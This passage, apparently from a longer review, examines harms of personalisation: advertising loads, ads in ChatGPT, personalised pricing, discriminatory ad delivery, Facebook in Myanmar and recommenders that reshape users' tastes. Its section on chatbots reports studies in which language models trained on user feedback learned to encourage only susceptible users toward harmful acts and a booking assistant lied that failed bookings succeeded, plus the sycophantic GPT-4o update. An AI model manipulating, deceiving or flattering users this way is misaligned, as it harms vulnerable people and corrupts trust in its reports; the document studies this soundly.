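On a free service, advertisers pay the platform and users give it their attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, measured how much users mind this by having 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most advertisements from one group, cutting the number relative to other content by 82%. For another group, it kept the number the same but swapped in advertisements that Facebook had chosen for other people.

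Each group had its own control group. In the control for the second group, the extension replaced each advertisement with itself, so that any technical side effects of the swap would be the same. The changes lasted about nineteen weeks.

| Outcome | Most advertisements hidden | Targeting removed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook, first six weeks | +0.65 minutes a day | No significant change |
| Time on Facebook, all nineteen weeks | +0.57 minutes a day | −1.7 minutes a day |
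| Payment wanted to give up Facebook for four weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

Hiding the advertisements increased time on Facebook by about 6% in the first six weeks. The increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was significant in analyses that reduced the influence of extremely heavy users. In both cases, the number of advertisements people saw had little effect on how much they used Facebook.

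Removing the targeting had a larger effect in the long run. People clicked on fewer advertisements and eventually spent 13% less time on Facebook. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that targeting improves the match between users and advertisements, and so may benefit users as well as the company.

There is good evidence that targeting matches people with advertisements they are more likely to click. Like viewing time, clicks are weaker evidence of user welfare. A man trying to stop gambling may click on betting advertisements more than any others, and this measure would count them as an excellent match. In one study, people also valued Facebook the same with and without targeting, although the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

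Facebook also personalises how many advertisements each user sees. About two-thirds of the variation in the daily share of advertisements in people's feeds came from lasting differences between users. Age was the best predictor of that share. The share was nearly two percentage points lower for users whom the researchers expected to cut back their use most when they saw more advertisements than it was for other users.

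A company that wants to maximise revenue would show more advertisements to users who are less likely to leave. Suppose two users each spend 60 minutes a day on a service, and each percentage point of advertising reduces the first user's time by 2 minutes and the second's by 4. If revenue is proportional to advertising share multiplied by time, the best shares are 15% for the first user and 7.5% for the second, so the first sees twice as many advertisements. She may not mind them, or she may find it hard to stop scrolling, but the company earns more from her in either case.

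Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also simulated a Facebook funded by subscriptions. Profits were similar to those from advertising, but users were worse off because many would leave rather than pay. This suggests that free, advertising-funded services can be a good deal for users. But the simulation holds the quality of posts constant, so it leaves out an advertising-funded company's incentive to show harmful posts that keep people on the site. It also assumes that someone who would want $100 to give up Facebook would pay only $5 to keep it. A higher figure would make subscriptions look better.

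### Advertisements in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Logged-in adults on the free and cheapest paid plans may see the advertisements in a labelled box below the answer. Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app (Goldman, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, 2026).

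EconoTimes describes how OpenAI's system chooses advertisements. It turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, which it uses to find advertisements that might fit. A language model then uses the chat to select candidates. Other software checks that they are relevant and comply with the rules, and an auction picks the winner and sets the price. If the user has left personalisation on, the choice can also draw on past chats and memory.

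OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version, each advertiser's bid is multiplied by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. If a tent maker bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.08, its score is 0.24. A car company that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.04 scores 0.20. The tent maker wins and pays 0.20 / 0.08 = $2.50 a click. Weighting bids by relevance gives the user some protection, but a high enough bid can still beat a more relevant advertisement.

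OpenAI says this system "aims to maximize both advertiser and user value". A system generally can't maximise two things at once, so this one has to weigh them against each other, and the help page doesn't give the weights.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) makes one main promise, that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also states that advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it knows or predicts belong to under-18s, and it excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation, and free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

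In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a chatbot's accuracy if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says the models and code for advertising are separate from those that write the replies. If so, a hotel chain can't pay to have ChatGPT recommend its hotels in an answer.

Separate code would not stop advertising from influencing which version of its chatbot OpenAI chooses. OpenAI could prefer a version that keeps people talking about things to buy, because those conversations leave more room for advertisements. None of its statements is evidence that it does this, but its promise is hard for outsiders to check. Researchers could ask the same questions from free accounts with and without advertisements and compare the products recommended. That would reveal direct influence, but not a change OpenAI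 had made to the model everyone uses.

OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Users can't compare an answer with the one they would have received if the company had no advertisers, so their trust is poor evidence that its answers are independent of advertisers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an advertisement talk to a chatbot sponsored by a business. The company began testing them in September. Its promise about ChatGPT's own answers gives these users little protection, because the sponsor has an interest in what its chatbot recommends.

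### From willingness to pay to a personalised price

Personalised pricing uses data about a buyer to decide how much to charge, but the system is normally built to benefit the seller. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) studied personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. The customers were businesses, mostly small ones in the main analysis.

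In September 2015, ZipRecruiter offered 7,866 new customers randomly chosen monthly prices. Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicts the probability that a customer with characteristics $x$ will buy at price $p$:

$$P(\text{buy} \mid p, x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha(x)+\beta(x)\,p)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the customer wants the service, and $\beta$, which is negative, reflects how much a higher price puts them off. The characteristics $x$ include the customer's state, the type of job and the benefits it offers. $P(\text{buy} \mid p, x)$ is the probability that the customer's willingness to pay exceeds the price. Since serving one more customer costs almost nothing, the seller picks the price that maximises $p \times P(\text{buy} \mid p, x)$.

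Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for both a café and a law firm, while $\beta$ is −0.01 for the café and −0.005 for the law firm. ZipRecruiter's best price is $157 for the café and $313 for the law firm. If it had to charge both the same, its best price would be about $231. Personalisation would therefore save the café $74 if it bought, and cost the law firm $82.

The table shows what the model predicted for the real customers. Consumer surplus is an average over everyone offered the service.

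| Pricing | Monthly price | Share who buy | Revenue per customer offered | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $99 | 25% | $25 | – |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39 | $95 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $47 | $71 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42 | $93 |

At ZipRecruiter, personalised prices reduced consumer surplus by 25% compared with the best single price, yet 63% of customers got a lower price. Most of them gained a little, while a minority with a high willingness to pay lost a lot. Small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to gain, and larger ones offering full-time jobs with good benefits were the most likely to lose. With prices capped at $499, the most ZipRecruiter's managers wanted to charge, consumer surplus fell by only 2%.

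Whether most customers gained depends on which price is used as the baseline. Dubé and Misra use $327, because a company that had analysed its data would charge about that much even without personalisation. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of personalisation, but ZipRecruiter had been charging $99. Every personalised price in the model was higher than that, with a median of $277, so a customer who remembered the old price would not see a saving. ZipRecruiter went on to charge everyone $249, and against that price the capped version reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

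In a second experiment that autumn, the company tested three kinds of pricing on more than 5,000 new customers. It earned $23 per customer at $99, $38 at $249 and $42 with capped personalised prices. These results were close to the model's predictions, though the difference between $38 and $42 was not quite statistically significant.

Restricting the data a seller can use doesn't always help buyers. Dubé and Misra simulated 62 sets of permitted data. Buyers were worse off in total under every set than under a single price, and some of the smaller sets left them worse off than the full data did. With coarse data, the seller may mistake a customer on a tight budget for one who can afford more.

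Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports simulations of ride-hailing in which personalised fares raised the platform's profits by about 8% and drivers' by 13%. Riders' total surplus fell by 2–3%, although 62.5% of riders gained. The riders who lost were those willing to pay more for a shorter wait.

Defenders of personalised pricing often argue that it charges the rich more and the poor less. The ZipRecruiter results fit that argument fairly well if small companies count as poor, but the argument is weaker when willingness to pay reflects need. Someone whose car has broken down on the way to a hospital will pay almost anything for a ride, whatever their income.

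### What US regulators have done about it

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from a study of what they call surveillance pricing. They had examined documents from companies that sell pricing tools, and reported that these tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements to set prices. The findings did not show how often sellers did this or how much it cost shoppers.

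New York passed its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in May 2025. When a business uses an algorithm and personal data to set a price for a particular consumer, it must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the law compelled businesses to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. A federal judge dismissed the case in October and the law took effect on 10 November, with penalties of up to $1,000 for each violation. Exceptions include some for insurers and for ride-hailing fares based on the length of a trip.

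The law allows personalised prices as long as the seller discloses that they are personalised. The seller need not say which data it used or what other people paid, so a customer can't tell whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price. The notice may still discourage sellers from personalising prices if they fear that customers will assume the price was raised. A notice that also gave the average price would help buyers more.

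Personalised pricing is hard to detect because an individual shopper can't tell a personalised price from a random one, as a dispute over the grocery delivery company Instacart shows. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and other groups reported that volunteers shopping at the same time had seen different prices for the same groceries, in some cases 23% apart. Instacart said that these were random tests that used no personal data. It ended them later that month, after Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating.

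### Job and housing advertisements that reach only some people

Personalisation can also harm third parties, who are affected by an output personalised for someone else. When a platform shows a job advertisement only to the people it predicts are most likely to click, everyone else misses it and has no way of knowing.

For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for different kinds of job, all with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi drivers reached one that was about 75% Black. Housing advertisements with identical targeting also reached audiences with different racial mixes.

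Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to build an audience of white people in some areas and Black people in others. They then inferred race from where each advertisement was seen.

An advertising auction can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an advertisement. Suppose a supermarket pays $1 per click, and the model gives women a 2.2% chance of clicking and men a 2.0% chance. The advertisement is then worth 2.2 cents when shown to a woman and 2.0 cents when shown to a man. If rival advertisements are worth 2.1 cents, the supermarket's advertisement is shown only to women, even though the model predicts that men are almost as likely to click.

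Ali and colleagues also made pictures almost completely transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could read them. Facebook still showed the stereotypically male pictures to more men and the stereotypically female ones to more women. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the platform's own predictions must have caused at least part of the difference.

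In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested the platform's best defence, that it sends each advertisement to the people most likely to be qualified. They advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces had different shares of men and women, such as delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart. Facebook showed the Domino's job to a more male audience, although the two jobs required similar qualifications. They found no such difference on LinkedIn. Neither study tracked who applied or was hired, so the size of the economic harm is unknown.

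In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Its new system tracks the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advertisement and adjusts delivery to bring the mix closer to that of the eligible audience. In a 2025 audit, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana and colleagues found that the system reduced the demographic differences between the two groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people.

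The settlement allows this because it measures the balance of the audience but not its size. If an advertisement used to reach 600 white and 400 Black users and now reaches 350 of each, the gap has closed, but fewer people in each group see the advertisement. The audit also tested an alternative method that reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so access can be made equal without reducing it.

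### Facebook and the Rohingya

Facebook's personalised feed has been accused of contributing to violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. For years, soldiers, politicians and nationalist monks used Facebook to spread hatred of them. From August 2017, the country's military killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in Myanmar, where most users regarded the platform as the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that Meta's algorithms had promoted hatred against the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses they suffered.

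Amnesty relied heavily on leaked internal documents. In one, from 2019, Meta employees wrote of strong evidence that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish. According to another, more than 70% of the views of a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from Facebook playing or suggesting it after another video, so most viewers had not gone looking for it.

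Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By then it had banned the head of Myanmar's military and hired more reviewers who could read Burmese. After Amnesty's report, Meta said that it supported efforts to hold the military accountable and that advice from local groups and the UN mission guided its safety work there. It had earlier refused refugees' request to fund a $1 million education project, saying that it doesn't directly engage in philanthropy.

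There is strong evidence that people used Facebook to incite hatred in Myanmar and that the company responded too slowly, and fairly good evidence that its ranking favoured such posts in general. It is unknown how much of the violence the ranking caused. The UN mission called for an independent investigation into how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and nobody has compared what people in Myanmar saw in 2017 with what a chronological feed would have shown them.

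The violence also had other powerful causes. The Rohingya had faced persecution for decades, including deadly violence in 2012, when few people in Myanmar were online. The military planned and carried out the attacks. Some of the false warnings that spread in September 2017 went through Facebook's private messages, which the feed's ranking doesn't select. Meta could still be responsible, since a company can share responsibility for a crime that would have happened without it. But a claim such as "the algorithm caused the genocide" goes beyond the evidence.

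### Whether a system can be for its user while others pay

Personalisation may harm other people even when the target user is well specified. Suppose a navigation app sends 1,000 drivers a day through a village to save each of them two minutes. The app correctly identifies its users and gives them what they want. The villagers get the noise and the danger, and the app's objective doesn't include their interests.

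Similarly, the Twitter audit showed that a social media feed can follow its readers' stated wishes and still spread attacks on their political opponents. Instagram's recommendations of teenagers' accounts to predatory adults are a worse case, because the system became more dangerous as it got better at predicting what those adults wanted.

The best counterargument is that companies assume too quickly that their users benefit. Twitter's engagement ranking picked political tweets that readers wanted less than those in the chronological feed. Someone in Myanmar who believed a false rumour about his Rohingya neighbours had been deceived, however long he spent reading about it. Users are often third parties too. A navigation app that saves a driver two minutes by sending her through someone else's village may also cost her sleep by sending traffic down her own street. A man who is never shown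 an ad for a cashier's job on Facebook is also a Facebook user.

This argument shows that some supposed conflicts between users and outsiders are failures to serve either group, but it doesn't remove every conflict. The villagers may not drive, and most people who read hateful posts about the Rohingya were never going to be the victims. Improving the system's understanding of its users would do nothing for outsiders like these, and could make things worse.

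A designer could account for outsiders by subtracting a fourth term from the objective, the expected harm to them. Suppose one post is worth 10 points to the user, platform and advertisers together, and another is worth 8. If the first does 4 points of harm to outsiders and the second does none, the first drops to 6 and the second ranks higher. This harm is hard to estimate because users leave clicks and ratings in the log, while the people a post is about usually leave nothing.

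A weight also lets enough benefit to users outweigh any harm. That may be acceptable for traffic noise, where the villagers' loss and the drivers' gain are at least comparable. A fixed limit makes more sense for incitement to violence or housing discrimination. US law already forbids housing discrimination however profitable it is, and a post that calls for an attack on a minority should not become acceptable because more people want to read it.

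## When the system changes the user it is fitted to

The failures described so far mostly involve people whose tastes stay the same. But tastes change, partly because of what a system shows people. If an app recommends more cookery videos, a viewer will probably watch more of them. Engineers then train the next version of the model on that viewing, and it recommends even more cookery. In this feedback loop, each new model is fitted to tastes that the previous one helped to shape.

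After a few months the viewer may be a keen cook, but the log looks much the same whether they already liked cookery or came to like it because of the app.

### The bedtime reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 am and 5 am until one clip appeared in the user's feed. Everyone else got the normal ranking.

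In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users from a reminder group with 100,000 from another group. During the campaign, the reminder group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 am and 5 am than the other group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, because it rarely tried such videos on them and so had little evidence that they would watch. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system adjusted its recommendations. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations that were gaming videos was 3.9% larger in the reminder group than in the other group. The share for anime was 2.5% larger, and the share for books was 2.4%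 smaller. The categories that gained tended to be those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the campaign.

The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected. The explanation is less certain, because Luo and colleagues inferred the retraining from changes in the feeds. The clips may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity videos. But the feeds stayed different after the boost ended, so the loop was probably involved even if they did.

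Only about one user in six in the reminder group saw a clip because of the boost, which implies that late-night use among those users nearly doubled. An effect that large from one short clip is surprising and needs to be replicated on another platform. A company that judged the campaign only by how many people saw a reminder would have called it a success.

### Why changing a user can pay

Nobody at the Chinese platform meant to keep people awake, but an objective can also reward a system for changing its users. Suppose a news app shows a man ten stories a day. If the stories cover a mixture of subjects, he opens five. If they are all football transfer rumours, he opens three a day for the first ten days and seven a day after that, because he has got to know the players and their agents.

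| Days counted | Stories opened, mixed feed | Stories opened, rumours only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 150 | 170 |

A system rewarded one day at a time chooses the mixture, because that earns it five rather than three. A system rewarded for the total over thirty days does better by turning him into a follower of transfer rumours, who is easier to predict and to satisfy. It can do this without any concept of manipulation, because his tastes are among the things that affect its future reward.

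Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and, once changed, cannot change back. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period it maximises its reward by changing them, however much reward it loses at first.

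Rewarding a system one step at a time removes this incentive to influence people, but it doesn't prevent influence. If the man had opened six rumours on the first day, the short-sighted system would have chosen rumours too, and changed him by accident. Short-sighted systems can also miss harm that appears later. Clickbait gets clicks but later makes readers trust the app less, and a system rewarded over many days could learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

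### Which self to serve

The impulsive and reflective selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model disagree at the same moment, but when a person changes, the disagreement is between her earlier and later selves. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman with health problems asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant has spent the weeks between soothing her worries about her health, she may be entirely satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

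Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define the person whose preferences count. These five show the main difficulties:

| Whose preferences count | Reason to choose them | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The present self, at each moment | That self has the experience | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| The earlier self | The system has not yet influenced it | Can hold people to views they have outgrown |
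| The final self | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores any objection the person had before the change |
| The reflective self | It represents what the person would want on careful thought | Somebody has to decide what that is |
| Every self the person could become | Nobody can object to the result | Often permits only doing nothing |

Serving the earlier self can still lead a system to influence the user, even though it seems the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him to become one. He would then hate the life, and the assistant would keep urging him to continue.

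We can't tell from the ratings alone which changes to a user are acceptable. In another example, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome. A child who hates her first piano lessons and then loves playing has much the same pattern of ratings.

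People usually take lessons in order to change, whereas somebody who opens a video app for ten minutes has not asked for new political opinions. Consent to being changed gives a designer better grounds for a decision than the ratings do, but it doesn't solve the whole problem, since a child's parents may have chosen piano lessons for her.

### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to discourage a recommender from changing its users in ways that designers have no particular reason to trust. Their method first trains a model on past behaviour to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new recommender. It then scores what the recommender shows against three sets of tastes:

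$$\text{objective} = E_{\text{now}} + \nu_1 E_{\text{start}} + \nu_2 E_{\text{random}}$$

$E_{\text{now}}$ is the expected engagement of the person as they are at that moment, and $E_{\text{start}}$ is how much the same items would have engaged them at the beginning. $E_{\text{random}}$ uses the tastes they would have developed if the feed had picked items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

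Suppose both weights are 1 and the news reader would have kept his original tastes under a random feed. The mixed feed scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 a day. Once he follows transfer rumours, the rumour feed scores 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 a day. Changing his tastes therefore no longer raises the total score, however many days the system counts.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose tastes they could observe directly. The table shows total engagement measured against each set of tastes.

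| Recommender | Present tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded step by step | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rewarded over many steps | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Rewarded over many steps, with the penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by changing users so that their choices were more predictable. What it showed them would have been worth nothing to them before the change. The step-by-step system shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, enough for a company to notice.

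The simulation shows that the penalty can work, but not that real recommenders need it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users. It also represented tastes as positions on a circle, and real tastes are far more complicated.

A more basic objection is that some change is good. If the app had offered beginners' Spanish instead of transfer rumours, and the man had gone from opening three lessons a day to seven, the penalty would have applied in the same way. A random feed is also a poor guide to healthy development, since few people learn a language from randomly chosen videos.

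Carroll and colleagues concede that their measure will penalise some harmless changes, and that nobody wants a system that keeps people's tastes fixed. They suggest using it to flag changes for investigation, and their framework lets designers add other kinds of change to the list of those they trust. Flagging is a reasonable use of the measure. People would still have to decide which changes are good, but someone would examine the changes before the system went live.

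### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments on real feeds can show whether ranking changes people's opinions as well as their viewing. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports an experiment run in the United States in summer 2023 without X's involvement. The researchers randomly assigned active users to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest had used the chronological one.

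The experiment therefore tested both switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it and switching it off for people who were used to it. The table shows the effect of each change, in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
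| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The group that could switch it off was three times as large, so having too few participants doesn't explain the difference. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

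The ranking favoured conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. It also showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. People who started using it began to follow conservative activists, and following an account puts its posts in the chronological feed too. With the ranking off, their feeds would still have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on.

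This helps explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. Long-term users kept following accounts they had chosen while it was on, so its influence persisted through a list they regarded as their own.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on news than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may have differed in ways that no survey recorded. The changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. They were also measured on one platform during one summer, and X can change its ranking at any time.

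### What the experiments imply about filter bubbles

A filter bubble is said to form when a feed shows people more and more of what they already agree with, until they rarely see other views and their own become more extreme. The best-known evidence against this comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election, in which academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

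That result is good evidence that switching off the ranking during a campaign doesn't quickly undo polarisation, but much weaker evidence that the ranking never had an effect, because the participants had already been using it. The X experiment also found no effect when it switched the algorithm off. To learn what Meta's ranking does to people's views, researchers would need to switch it on for people who had not been using it.

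Yet on X, the algorithmic feed showed Democrats more conservative posts than the chronological one did, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a filter bubble. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts they saw in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Most of their isolation came from the accounts they followed. But the ranking also gave people on both sides an especially large number of posts by activists they agreed with.

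X's ranking seems to have pushed its users in one political direction rather than reinforcing their existing opinions. This is arguably the more serious problem, because a company's ranking could shift public opinion without making anybody more polarised. Showing people a wider range of views would not necessarily fix it.

### Chatbots that learn whom they can manipulate

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most of these users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in.

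Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A simple calculation shows why so few are enough. Suppose that among 1,000 users, 20 are susceptible, and the two kinds of advice get these ratings:

| Advice | Thumbs-up from ordinary users (980) | Thumbs-up from susceptible users (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
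| Cautious to everyone | 80% | 20% | 788 |
| Encouraging to everyone | 10% | 90% | 116 |
| Encouraging only to susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 802 |

Telling the users apart adds only 14 thumbs-up, but training still rewards it. In the experiment, the model received a description of each user's character, and the descriptions of susceptible users often suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

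Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the harm because it affected so few people. Mixing in safety training helped little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where a booking assistant had learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but began talking customers out of their trips.

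In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested 11 models of different sizes in adapted versions of three of these settings. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting, but more when acting as a general-purpose chatbot that gave advice about risky actions or answered political questions.

Further tests on the advice setting suggested a reason. Larger models became more cautious when their instructions called them therapists and described the user as vulnerable, but they were also better at detecting from a user's writing that the person wanted approval, and at exploiting it. Two mid-sized models that had not yet had safety training did about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, so size alone did not protect users. All 11 models were small by current standards, and the users were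 again simulated.

Real feedback has caused a milder version of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode shows that users' ratings can help teach a chatbot to flatter people, but it does not show that the model singled out susceptible users.

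Meta has run the whole loop on real users of its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, each trained partly on conversations with earlier versions to make the characters more engaging. Of the eight versions tested after the public launch, seven increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. Training on conversations with the latest model worked better than training on conversations with older models.

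Meta's team decided against rewarding the model directly for predicted thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter. The team still used predictions of who would give a thumbs-up or keep talking to help select training examples, but the main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging.

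This is a sensible precaution against one known bias, but the goal was still engagement. Each comparison of versions lasted seven days, about as long as the five-day DeepMind trial that found little effect of personalisation on attachment. Nie and colleagues do not report whether people who talked to the characters for months became lonelier, more dependent or happier, or whether the later versions treated susceptible users differently from everyone else.

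## Ways to specify the user better, and how well they work

People can correct a poorly specified system in several ways. Users can tell the system when it is wrong, engineers can rank by something other than engagement, designers can decide what is good for people, and auditors can ask the people affected what went wrong. Experiments on controls, rankings and filters have had mixed results. The case for auditing person by person still rests on argument rather than experiments.

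### Telling the system it is wrong

TikTok users can mark a video as "Not Interested". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using accounts run by software on simulated phones. In one test, an account searched for cooking, watched 25 results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching every cooking video and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

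The researchers then copied an account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently from then on.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its next 200 |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

After accounts pressed the button, their feeds showed no statistically significant difference from that of an account with no history. This is a good result because the accounts watched each video before rejecting it, so the button had to outweigh the viewing. Fifteen further runs covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, pressing the button reduced videos on the subject more than skipping did, and in the other five there was no clear difference.

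When some accounts later went back to watching the subject, it returned to their feeds in 11 of 15 runs if they had only skipped the videos, and in 5 of 15 if they had pressed the button. Bringing the subject back seems reasonable for cooking, since someone who starts watching recipes again has probably changed their mind. But a man who is trying to stop gambling and watches a betting video in a weak moment needs the app to keep to his earlier request. TikTok also has keyword filters, which may suit him better, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test them.

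The main weakness of such controls is that people have to find them and keep using them. TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the share menu or behind a long press, and few people would press it as consistently as a program does. Kaplan and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely adopt controls like these, but give no figure for TikTok. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier's X experiment already used the chronological feed before it began, so an easily reached option can attract a sizeable minority, at least among active users who volunteer for a study.

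Tests of controls also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests three years later and got significantly different results. Small changes in how the simulated users behaved also affected the findings.

Chatbot users can say what they want, and the PRISM-X participants rated written instructions as the most acceptable kind of personal data. But the system may apply a request too widely. For example, a request for kindness after a painful event made the Claude models miss more errors in mathematics.

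### The right to a feed without profiling

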